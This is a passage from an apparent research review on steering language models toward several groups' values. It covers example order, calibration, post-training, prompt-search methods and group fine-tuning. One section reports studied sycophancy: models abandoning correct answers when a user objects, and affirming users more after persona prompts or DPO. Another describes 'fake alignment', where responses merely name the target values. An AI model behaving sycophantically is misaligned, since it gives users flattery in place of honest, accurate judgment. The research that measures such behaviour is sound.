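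They proposed choosing a better order instead. The model generates new test inputs by continuing the prompt. The method discards the labels of these inputs, runs every order on them, and ranks orders higher when their predicted labels are more evenly spread. It measures this spread by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of predictions that each label receives. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common. The method improved accuracy by a relative 13% across the eleven tasks.

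Both remedies assume that an unbiased model would predict each label about equally often. This is reasonable for a balanced set of film reviews but often wrong for values. Suppose group A approves of 80% of a certain kind of answer, and the model correctly gives "N/A" an 80% chance of approval. If the model gives a particular answer a 75% chance of approval, calibration divides 0.75 by 0.8 to get 0.94 for approval, and 0.25 by 0.2 to get 1.25 for disapproval. The corrected prediction is therefore disapproval, because calibration has removed the group's real tendency to approve. A developer could aim for the group's real approval rate instead of an even split, but would have to know that rate first.

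Calibration also can't restore a minority's view on particular questions. It applies the same factors to every question, so it can make disapproval more common overall, but not specifically on the questions where group B would disapprove.

### Whether order effects have shrunk

The most useful recent comparison is *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They tested fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on topic classification, exam questions and mathematics. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and arranged each set in ten random orders. Each prompt held 8 to 28 examples.

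Changing the order of the examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for changing the examples while keeping a fixed ordering rule. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about 6 points. That is much less than the gaps reported in 2021, but enough to change which of two prompting methods looks better in a test.

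Larger models were usually steadier. Among Qwen2.5 models, the figure fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion. But it was 2.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, higher than for the two smaller Llama models. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0 points).

Order effects have probably shrunk, but nobody has measured by how much under matching conditions. For small models, the reported spread fell from around 10 points to around 2. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the early tests mostly used four examples while Li and colleagues used at least eight, and the 2021 spreads also include differences between sets of examples. The largest older model also had a small spread already. On a set of news topics that both studies used, Lu and colleagues reported a spread of 11.6 points for a GPT-2 model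 but only 1.7 for the largest GPT-3. The average across the newer models was 2.7. Much of the apparent progress may therefore be that small models now behave as the largest one did in 2020. The tests also did not include the full-size commercial models of 2025 and 2026.

Individual answers can also change with the order of examples even when accuracy doesn't. Two orders that each give 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions could produce different answers to as many as 40% of them, if the errors fall on different questions. This may not matter much for classification, but it matters a great deal to a person from group B who asks a single question and gets an answer that depends on how a developer happened to arrange the examples.

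Developers can search for a good order if they have labelled practice questions. In tests by Li and colleagues, trying 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the best order's accuracy on classification, and the benefit of more practice questions levelled off at around 250. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another set. A minority group with 250 spare rated questions might also gain more from adding them to the prompt. Averaging predictions over several orders, the remedy from the Bayesian work, requires more computation but no extra ratings.

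### Position within the prompt

Newer studies don't agree on which position has the most influence. *In-Context Alignment at Scale*, an ICML 2025 workshop poster by Madan and Subramanian, tested how well models follow new facts and rules in a prompt, particularly ones that contradict what the models learned in training. When the rules were similar to one another, models used those at the start and end of the prompt more reliably than those in the middle. Otherwise, position had a limited effect. Accuracy fell as the number of new facts grew, although larger models generally handled the increase better.

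Position mattered when a list contained many similar rules, and a list of ratings from two groups also contains many similar items. The result may not apply to ratings, because a rule states directly what an example only illustrates. If it does, a minority whose examples are in the middle of a long list would lose influence.

*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT mostly favored labels listed earlier, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias.

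*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why the effect of recency might vary between models. Some attention heads in the models it studied give more weight to later examples. Other things being equal, they give the last example about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first (a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 on a logarithmic scale). Other heads, which the paper calls "brakes", have the opposite effect. With twelve examples the two effects roughly cancel, and shuffling the examples leaves the average margin between answers unchanged.

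An average over many shuffles does not guarantee that each shuffle gives the same answer. The balance also seems hard to adjust with ordinary training. The researchers expected further training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes in Qwen3-4B, but after 400 steps they detected no difference from training on short prompts.

### Prompts with many examples, and reasoning models

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, studied prompts with up to thousands of examples and found that, on some tasks, shuffling the examples had less effect than in short prompts. However, accuracy fell when examples with the same label were grouped together. Listing all of group A's ratings and then all of group B's could easily create such blocks when A mostly approves and B mostly disapproves. Mixing the two groups' examples throughout the prompt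 seems safer, although the experiment did not involve groups.

When examples include worked reasoning, adding more of them may make accuracy more sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of each set of examples and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. On classification tasks, the deviation stayed low in long prompts, as in earlier work. On reasoning tasks, where the examples contained chains of thought (the intermediate steps that lead to an answer), it grew as the researchers added examples. This happened with both Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering.

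Preference examples could fall on either side of this divide. A bare rating from 1 to 5 resembles classification, while an example that also explains why a group approves, like the prompts of Adams and colleagues, which include a sentence of reasoning, is closer to a worked solution. Adding reasons may help a model understand a group, but it might also make the result depend more on order. An experiment could easily test this by using the same ratings with and without reasons.

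Examples may not help reasoning models at all. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, giving them relevant worked examples found by a search program. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% compared with no examples, and three examples lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

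These losses don't show that reasoning models would ignore a group's preferences. A model can often solve a mathematics problem without help, but it needs some information about a group to work out what that group wants. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 readily followed the prompt when it conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, although very long prompts made the model erratic. That test covered only facts, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model would also set aside a value judgment that it learned in training.

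### When one example contradicts the rest

A single dissenting example in a mixed prompt can have too much influence, although the usual worry is that the majority will outweigh the minority. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) changed one example in a prompt so that it followed a different rule from the others. Models had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used in one task, and what invented words meant in the other. Without examples, models could only guess, so the answers had to come from the prompt.

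Across two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, one contradictory example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when the prompt contained seven correct examples and one wrong one. In the arithmetic task, when the contradictory example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The size of the effect depended on the contradictory example's position in the prompt.

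Jiao and colleagues then looked inside the models and detected both rules in the early and middle layers. A clear prediction formed only in the late layers. Some attention heads gave too much weight to certain positions, and some later heads shifted support towards the minority rule. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

This is a problem for a simple account of dilution. A learner that assumed one rule plus occasional mistakes would follow the seven examples and treat the eighth as a mistake. The tested models often followed the eighth example instead. If values worked the same way, a prompt with one rating from group B might swing an answer far more than B's share justifies, and moving that rating might undo the effect. But the result may not carry over to values, because the models had no prior leaning toward any of the arithmetic operations and may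 well have one on whether a person should lend money to a sister.

### The pull of the prior on subjective tasks

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, studied how a model's prior (the answers it tends to give before seeing any examples) influences its answers on two tasks where reasonable people disagree: naming the emotions in a piece of text, and naming moral concerns, such as care, loyalty or authority, in Reddit posts. They tested two sizes each of Llama-2 and Llama-3, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

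To measure the prior, the researchers gave a model 45 examples with labels drawn at random from the data, regardless of the text. They then used the correct labels and measured how much the predictions changed. If the predictions barely change, the posterior has "collapsed" to the prior, meaning the model has learned the kind of task from the prompt but not how this person judges.

The main comparison changed only the labels and kept the texts and their order. Some prompts used one annotator's labels, while others used the annotators' majority vote (the aggregate). The models matched the aggregate poorly. When the researchers ranked the individual annotators and the aggregate by how well the final predictions fitted each, the aggregate averaged the 22nd percentile. Putting its real labels in the prompt also improved the fit less than average.

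Majority voting can produce a pattern of labels that matches no annotator's views. Suppose three annotators each object to a different two of three posts. Every post then gets two objections, so the majority objects to all three, though no annotator does. Chochlakis and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies lead models to treat the labels as noise and ignore them. Merging several groups' ratings into a single set of preference examples may cause the same problem.

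The model often did better for annotators who disagreed more with the majority. Of 24 correlations between an annotator's closeness to the majority and either the model's accuracy for that annotator or its improvement over the prior, 17 were negative. Six of these were statistically significant, as was one of the positive correlations. One annotator labelled posts with "authority" whenever they mentioned an authority figure. With that annotator's labels, GPT-4o mini's F1 score for authority, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false labels, rose from 0.23 to 0.40. Models can apparently learn an unusual view if the examples reflect it consistently.

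A "minority" here means a person who disagrees with the other annotators, not a member of a smaller social group. The study covered eleven annotators and used test sets of only 71 to 100 texts, and its evidence is correlational. More importantly, each prompt contained either one person's labels or a single vote, never two people's labels side by side. The result therefore supports giving each viewpoint its own prompt, but it doesn't show which viewpoint the model would follow in a shared one. A much smaller model given ordinary training on the same tasks also beat every language model by a wide margin.

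Asking for reasoning does not seem to remove the prior's influence. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan et al., 2024) found that larger models' answers on emotion and morality tasks also collapsed to the prior when the examples included chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Whether post-training makes models harder to steer

A model's prior depends partly on post-training, the stage that follows training on general text prediction, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this stage makes models worse at adapting to examples by comparing pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

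They distinguish two uses of examples. Capability elicitation brings out something the model already knows, such as how to translate. In-context steerability is the ability to override the model's prior with new information, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Most steerability tasks involved predicting a single person's judgments, and others involved random numbers or varied texts.

Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between a pretrained model and its post-trained version, and raised it in 7. Two of the seven improvements were on predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. But on general capability tasks, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 cases and fell in 2. Post-training seems to weaken a model's ability to adapt to a particular person without weakening its use of examples in general.

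Accuracy alone understates the change. One task was to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from the same person's other answers.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | Typical probability of the true answer, pretrained | Typical probability of the true answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1% |
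| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% |

Sorensen and colleagues report average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real answer. The last two columns convert that loss back into a probability. Accuracy dropped by about two points at most. But the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so when they were wrong, they gave almost no probability to the person's real answer. This matters a lot for distributional pluralism, though it matters little if a developer only needs the most likely answer.

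The paper proposes a different kind of post-training, also called Spectrum Tuning, which trains the pretrained model on over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. Each training text has a description of the task followed by examples in random order, such as one person's answers to many questions. The model learns only from its errors in predicting the outputs, not the descriptions or questions. For the first answer, it has to spread its probability over all the answers that fit the description, and with each further example it has to adjust to that person. The random order also teaches the model to treat the examples as exchangeable.

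On new tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but the accuracy of the top answer improved in only 3, fell in 2 and was unchanged in 10. On the survey task, the probability Gemma typically gave the true answer rose to 26%, and its accuracy rose to 42.6%. The method therefore mostly reverses the harm done by ordinary post-training. It requires retraining, so it isn't an inference-time fix. Developers who use a closed commercial model can't apply it or switch to the pretrained version.

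It is still unclear why ordinary post-training has this effect. The paper suggests that post-training creates strong priors or trains too heavily on questions with one right answer, but it does not test these explanations separately.

### From classification to group preferences

The experiments fall into four types according to what they count as a right answer.

| Source of the right answer | Experiments | What must also be true for groups |
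|---|---|---|
| A fixed correct label or solution | Lu and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Ratings influence a model as class labels do |
| A rule that only the prompt reveals | Jiao and colleagues | The model's own values don't decide the conflict |
| One person's judgments | Chochlakis and colleagues; most of the example-based tasks of Sorensen and colleagues | A group is as consistent as a single person |
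| A population's survey answers | The distribution tests of Sorensen and colleagues | Results without examples also hold with them |

The first assumption is plausible for majority-label bias when two groups disagree consistently. If group A nearly always approves and group B nearly always disapproves, the majority label matches the majority group's view. The assumption fails when each group approves half of the answers, but not the same half. The labels in the prompt are then balanced, but a model could still follow A on every question, and balancing or calibrating the labels would not reveal this.

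The assumption about consistency is also doubtful, because members of a group disagree with one another. A prompt with ratings from twenty members of group B may look more like the aggregate labels that models tended to ignore than like one annotator's clear pattern. A developer could check this by comparing prompts that use one typical member's ratings with prompts that use ratings from many members.

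The survey tests come closest to measuring group preferences, but they did not use examples. Sorensen and colleagues gave the model a setting and a question, then compared its answer probabilities with the distribution of real answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, post-training raised Gemma's Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.094 to 0.270 and Llama's from 0.108 to 0.163, so the post-trained models start further from the population's answers before any examples are added.

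Examples may also help some groups more than others. *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning* (2024) used survey data to predict the opinions of groups defined by traits such as race, age, income and party. Prediction error generally fell with more examples in the prompt, but non-Hispanic white Americans had lower error overall and benefited more from the examples. Giving each group the same number of examples would therefore not guarantee equally accurate predictions. The experiment varied the number of examples in the prompt but not the balance between groups that disagree.

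A search found no study that directly varies a minority's share of the preference examples. The nearest match, *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024), varied the share of examples from a minority group in prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that predictions were fairer when the prompts favored the minority. But the task was to predict people's incomes from census-type records, so each prediction had a correct answer that didn't depend on anyone's values.

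*BiasICL* (2025) varies the gap between two demographic groups' shares of positive labels in prompts for models that read images, and measures how the gap between the model's average predictions for those groups changes. To adapt this measure to preferences, a researcher could fill a fixed-length prompt with ratings from groups A and B, raise B's share from 0 to 100% in steps, and shuffle the examples many times at each step. Comparing the model's answers with held-out ratings from each group would show how much influence each added example gives B. Running every prompt with and without group labels would show whether the labels protect a small group.

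## Benchmark tests of prompts written for several values or groups

Researchers can compare many prompts cheaply if a judge model rates the answers or a program checks them against survey data. Most methods compared this way avoid the mixed prompt. Some put several values into one instruction, some score each possible answer against a profile of values, and some give the model one group at a time. The results therefore provide little evidence about dilution, but they do indicate how far a prompt can move a model towards particular values.

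### One instruction for several values

When researchers asked GPT-4o to honour several values at once, its answers left some of them out. *PICACO*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats this as an example of the instruction bottleneck described earlier. Its method, also called PICACO, automatically searches for a better-worded instruction without changing the model's parameters or activations. The researchers used it on both closed commercial models and open ones.

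The search looks for the instruction e that maximises a quantity called total correlation:

e* = argmaxₑ [ Σₖ Iₑ(vₖ; y | x) − Iₑ(V; y | x) ]

Here x is a user's question, y is the model's response, and V is the full set of values v₁, v₂ and so on. I is mutual information, which measures how much seeing the response reduces uncertainty about a value. The first term rewards responses that carry information about each value separately. The second term subtracts the information they carry about the whole set, and the paper describes this subtraction as reducing redundancy and conflict.

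These quantities are impractical to calculate for a large language model, so the method gives each response a working score instead:

β Σₖ log q_ω(vₖ | x, y) − log q_φ(s | x, y)

The first part comes from GPT-4o-mini, which judges how well the response expresses each value. The second part penalises copying. It measures the similarity between the response and s, a text that expresses the values but does little to answer the question. The number β sets the balance between the two parts. (The full formula has one more term, for responses written without the instruction. It is the same for every candidate instruction, so it doesn't affect which one wins.)

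Adding the logarithms of the probabilities penalizes responses that ignore a value. Suppose one response expresses tradition with probability 0.9 and stimulation with probability 0.1, while another expresses each with probability 0.5. Both average 0.5. But adding logarithms ranks responses by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the balanced response scores higher.

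The search alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds:

1. **Response enhancement.** The model answers 50 practice questions under the current instruction. For each question, the program keeps the ten responses with the best scores so far.
2. **Instruction refinement.** The model proposes new instructions. The program keeps the one that makes the stored responses most probable, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

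The researchers tested five sets of values. Two of them use the basic human values described by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz:

- Confucianism: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security.
- Modern liberalism: universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation.
- Helpfulness: coherence, complexity, verbosity and helpfulness.
- Harmlessness: non-toxicity, fairness, information safety and responsible uses.
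- Helpful-harmless balance: all eight values from the previous two sets.

The researchers assembled the Confucian and liberal sets from writings about those traditions, and they concede that linking hedonism with liberalism may oversimplify liberalism. A high score therefore means an answer expresses the four listed values, not necessarily that Confucians or liberals would recognise the answer as their own.

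GPT-4o rated the answers to 800 test questions per set from 1 to 5. The table gives its scores for the two Schwartz-value sets. URIAL is a hand-written prompt that combines an instruction with example conversations. OPRO is an earlier method that also improves instructions automatically over several rounds.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Confucian | GPT-3.5-Turbo, liberal | Llama-3.1-8B, Confucian | Llama-3.1-8B, liberal |
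|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.411 | 2.661 | 3.288 | 2.671 |
| Plain value instruction | 3.306 | 2.728 | 3.164 | 2.653 |
| URIAL | 3.622 | 3.030 | 3.530 | 3.030 |
| OPRO | 3.713 | 2.961 | 3.437 | 2.925 |
| PICACO | 3.788 | 3.135 | 3.471 | 2.987 |

On the Confucian set, simply telling either model which values to express lowered its score. PICACO raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 3.411 to 3.788, but OPRO achieved about four-fifths of that gain, so the total-correlation objective seems to add little. On Llama-3.1-8B, the hand-written URIAL prompt beat PICACO on both sets. URIAL's score depended on the quality of its examples, since a similar prompt with examples written by GPT-4o scored 3.316 on the Confucian set, compared with 3.530 for URIAL.

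URIAL did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. A further test of GPT-3.5-Turbo used 72 prompts from another benchmark, including creative writing and replies to online threads. On the Confucian set, URIAL scored 2.648, far below the 3.491 scored with no instruction. PICACO scored 3.598 and a plain instruction scored 3.522, a lead of 0.08 points for PICACO, compared with 0.48 in the main test.

The instruction bottleneck was also much less visible for helpfulness than for Confucian values. A plain instruction raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the helpfulness set from 3.891 to 4.247, and PICACO reached only 4.287. Scores tended to fall as the number of helpful and harmless values rose from two to eight. PICACO balanced the values better than Modular Pluralism, which draws on several small models trained for different communities.

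### Newer models, empty mentions and real conflicts

The bottleneck may be partly a weakness of older models. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, plain instructions worked much better than they did with GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama-3.1-8B. PICACO still produced the largest gain on o4-mini. With PICACO, GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored higher than o4-mini did without instructions, which could matter to a developer who wants to use a cheaper model. The paper has no results for the leading models of 2026, so it's unclear how much an automatic search could still improve their results.

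On the two Schwartz-value sets, some responses scored high on each value by naming the values and adding generic remarks that had little to do with the question. The paper calls this "fake alignment". To counter it, the researchers multiplied the scores on these sets by a rating of the response's relevance, which also came from a judge model. This correction may partly explain the plain instruction's poor Confucian score, since it lowers the score of a response that lists four virtues but ignores the question.

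GPT-4o-mini guided the search and GPT-4o scored the results, and two models from the same company may favor similar answers. The researchers repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge, and PICACO kept its lead on most of the scores. It also did about as well when a model from another company guided the search. Three human judges agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Krippendorff's alpha of up to 0.93 (1 means perfect agreement). These checks make it unlikely that PICACO's prompts merely suit one judge, but they can't establish that a traditional or adventurous person would be happy with the answers.

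For groups that disagree, the most serious limitation is that PICACO mainly targets values that do not conflict. The researchers tested two opposed pairs, tradition with hedonism and self-direction with conformity, but only as case studies. They also outline an extension that splits each value into a part shared with the others and a part incompatible with them. A weight, λ, sets how strongly the search favors including the incompatible parts. With a high λ, the model may produce a compromise. With λ at zero or below, it ignores or avoids the incompatible parts and expresses only what the values have in common.

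The extension is a theoretical proposal without test results. Both settings could fail two groups that want different things. In one of the paper's examples, a person who values security hopes that nothing bad will happen, and a person who values stimulation wants new challenges. They share a need to feel capable of dealing with the world. Both might accept that description, but it doesn't help either decide whether to leave a safe job.

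### Scoring each answer against a profile

Another approach leaves the final choice to a formula. In few-shot comparative regression, the method proposed in *Steerable Pluralism*, a language model rates several ready-made answers on named attributes, and a formula picks the answer closest to a target profile. ("Regression" here means predicting a number.) It works as follows:

1. For each attribute, such as loyalty, the prompt gives a definition, a scale and five scored examples. A program picks examples that resemble the new question and makes sure that, together, they cover every level of the scale.
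2. The model writes a short reason and a score for each answer. It sees all the answers at once, which makes the method "comparative".
3. The formula measures the distance between each answer's scores s and the target profile t, and picks the answer with the smallest distance:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

For the earlier question about lending a sister a month's pay, the model might score two answers on loyalty and liberty. In this example, group A's profile is 0.8 for loyalty and 0.5 for liberty, and group B's is 0.2 and 1.0.

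| Answer | Loyalty | Liberty | Distance from A's profile | Distance from B's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lend it" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| "Don't" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

For "lend it" and group A, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.22. The formula picks "lend it" for A and "don't" for B. The model doesn't have to score the answers again for B, because only the target has changed.

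This design largely avoids dilution. The examples show the model what a loyal answer looks like, not whether to prioritize loyalty, so group A's examples can't outweigh B's by outnumbering them. The difficulty is instead in writing the profile, since a group whose members disagree may not have a single one. The formula also scores answers by how closely they match the target, so an answer with more liberty than group A asked for gets a lower score even if nobody in A would object. It can only choose among answers that somebody has already supplied.

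Adams and colleagues adapted two datasets to test the method. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies. Three crowd workers annotated each reply, and the researchers converted the annotations into scores for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A choice counted as correct if the chosen answer's human-derived scores were closest to the target, so choosing at random would be correct about half the time.

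The main comparison was with a prompt that described the target profile in words and asked the model to choose. For both methods, the researchers combined five runs of the model and averaged accuracy over 50 or 60 sampled target profiles.

| Benchmark and model | Profile described in the prompt | Few-shot comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
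| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method did best in every comparison, but its accuracy on moral questions was not far above chance. It led there by roughly 10 to 14 of the 336 test questions. Using a much larger model raised accuracy on HelpSteer2 by over nine points but barely helped on moral questions. People probably agree more easily on whether a reply is long or coherent than on whether it respects authority, and only three people gave each reply its moral labels.

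Most of the benefit seems to come from scoring and choosing in separate steps rather than from the examples. In a simpler test with one run per question, examples raised the accuracy of comparative regression by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Ordinary few-shot prompting, which added examples of correct choices to the prompt that described the profile, was of practically no use, changing accuracy by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. However, the models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the target was an abstract list of levels, which may be harder to infer from five choices than the outlook of a familiar group.

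The formula also reduced the influence of the models' training. Without a target, the models tended to choose answers that scored highly on the attributes. Describing a profile with low levels of every attribute did not fully overcome this preference, whereas comparative regression was about as accurate for low profiles as for high ones. Comparative regression is slower, however, because it needs a separate, longer prompt for each attribute.

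### Examples that a model labels for itself

Preference examples usually have to come from people, and a small group may not be able to supply many. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested whether a model could generate them from information it already contains about a group. They used an existing algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for a set of labels that fit well together.

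The algorithm starts with statements about a group, such as a claim that most Brazilians would choose a certain answer to a survey question, and randomly labels each one true or false. It then repeatedly proposes changing a label, measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and generally keeps the change if the predictions improve. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the predictions worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre set of labels. The best labeled set from several searches becomes the examples in the final prompt, which a post-trained version of the same model uses to answer new questions about the group.

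Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training can weaken a model's ability to adapt to particular people, which is a reason to use the pretrained model for the labels. But the algorithm cannot find views that are missing from the training text.

Mahbub and colleagues compared these examples with a persona prompt that described the group without examples and with a few-shot prompt whose labels came from the majority answers in real surveys. GlobalOpinionQA covered 13 countries, and OpinionQA covered Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States. The figures are for Llama-3.1-70B.

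| Prompt | GlobalOpinionQA | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Persona description only | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| Examples labelled by the model | 71.7% | 81.9% |
| Examples labelled from surveys | about 71% | 81.0% |

Examples worked clearly better than the persona prompt, and the model's own labels were as useful as the real ones. (The paper gives the GlobalOpinionQA score with survey labels as 71.2% in one place and 70.9% in another.) The pattern was similar when the model chose between two responses for a given type of user, where it scored 78.7% with its own labels and 79.2% with real ones. On open-ended political questions, a judge model rated how well the answers represented each group. The rating for Republicans rose from 2.80 with a persona prompt to 3.88 with the model's own examples, while the rating for Democrats was already 4.75 and hardly changed.

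To find out why imperfect labels can match real ones, the researchers altered the model's labels so that just as many were correct but they were no longer consistent with one another. Accuracy fell in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models and four datasets. The size of the drop on GlobalOpinionQA is uncertain because the paper's text describes a gap of about eight points but its detailed results imply fewer than five. The overall drop in accuracy agrees with the earlier finding by Chochlakis and colleagues that one annotator's consistent labels work better than majority votes.

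Coherence can work against distributional pluralism and dissenting members of a group, because a coherent set of labels may be closer to a stereotype than to the people it describes. Stereotyped answers would not lower the score on this test, because the correct answer is the one that most of the group gave. The examples significantly improved accuracy for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents, who are politically mixed. By country, accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

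For poorly served countries, the researchers took four of the labels about which the algorithm was least certain, replaced them with correct human answers and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they corrected four randomly chosen labels. The figures were 76% and 61% for Britain, and 61% and 54% for Indonesia. If it proved reliable, this method could help a small group with very little human data, but the evidence is limited. Accuracy for Nigeria started at roughly 50%, so correcting random labels apparently made it worse, which suggests that the search can be erratic.

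The approach also requires a capable model. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the model's own examples lowered performance on three of the four datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched the full benefit of survey labels, while the other models recovered roughly half to two-thirds of it.

### Persona prompts, fine-tuning and sycophancy

A persona prompt can be as short as one line, and its wording affects what a test measures. Mahbub and colleagues asked models to predict a group's opinion, which tests knowledge about the group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, told models that the user belonged to a group and then measured which opinion the models preferred. This tests whether a model adopts the group's view when it learns that the user is a member, which a model might reasonably decline to do.

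The study, from August 2026, used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It defined 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. The researchers turned the survey questions into ordinary chat messages and generated replies that argued for each answer. They then compared the persona line with two kinds of fine-tuning:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce replies that argued for the group's most common answer.
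- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on pairs of replies, making the group's most common answer more likely relative to another answer.

Both used the same pairs, 13,500 to 28,170 per group depending on how the group was defined. The test measured how often the model's preferred answer to a new question matched the group's most common answer. The results are averages over the 13 groups.

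| Model | No adjustment | Persona line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.5% | 39.9% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 41.2% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 41.4% | 41.4% | 46.6% | 47.8% |

The persona line helped two models slightly, made no difference to one and slightly harmed another. Comparing it with training is unfair because the prompt supplied only a label, while training used thousands of opinions. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the persona line as a minimum baseline, not as a rival to fine-tuning. A prompt with some of the same survey answers as examples would have been a more demanding comparison, but the study did not include one.

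Fine-tuning helped some groups more than others, even though groups defined by the same trait received equal amounts of training data. Under DPO, the average match rose from about 40% to 53% for Democrats and from 35% to 42% for Republicans. Women also gained more than men. The researchers caution that these differences are not necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may be further from the model's starting point or less consistent.

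The study's main interest was in side effects. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment. The seven measures came from tasks unrelated to the survey questions:

| Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Replies to 200 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | How warmly the reply affirms the author; how fully it accepts the author's account; how much it hedges |
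| 1,002 factual questions, with and without a hint from the user | Accuracy lost when the hint is misleading; average change in accuracy over all hints |
| 1,000 questions followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Correct answers changed to wrong ones; overall loss of accuracy |

The persona line shifted these seven measures about as much as DPO did, though it did far less to match the group's opinions. A developer who adds a line about the user's politics may therefore change how the model handles an unrelated disagreement without making it represent the user's group much better. Supervised fine-tuning changed style the most, making replies to the Reddit posts more direct for every group and model, by over one point on a five-point scale.

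Some of the shifts were away from flattery. DPO training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more affirming towards Reddit posters, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less so. Averaging the seven measures into one sycophancy score would hide much of this, because rises on some measures cancel falls on others.

Some of what the tests record as sycophancy may be a difference in values. In one example, the writer had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, and then got into trouble with his supervisor over his lunch break. A model trained on Democrats' answers told him he wasn't the bad guy and suggested that the employer had staffing problems. A model trained on Republicans' answers defended workplace rules. The first reply scores higher for affirmation, but it could reflect a different view of family and work. The factual tasks don't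 have this ambiguity, since each question has a correct answer whatever the user believes.

The study trained each model only once per group, and all four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the smaller differences may not appear in other training runs or larger models. The study also did not test activation steering. The same seven measures could be used to check whether adding a group's steering vector also makes a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

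## A study in which group members rated the answers

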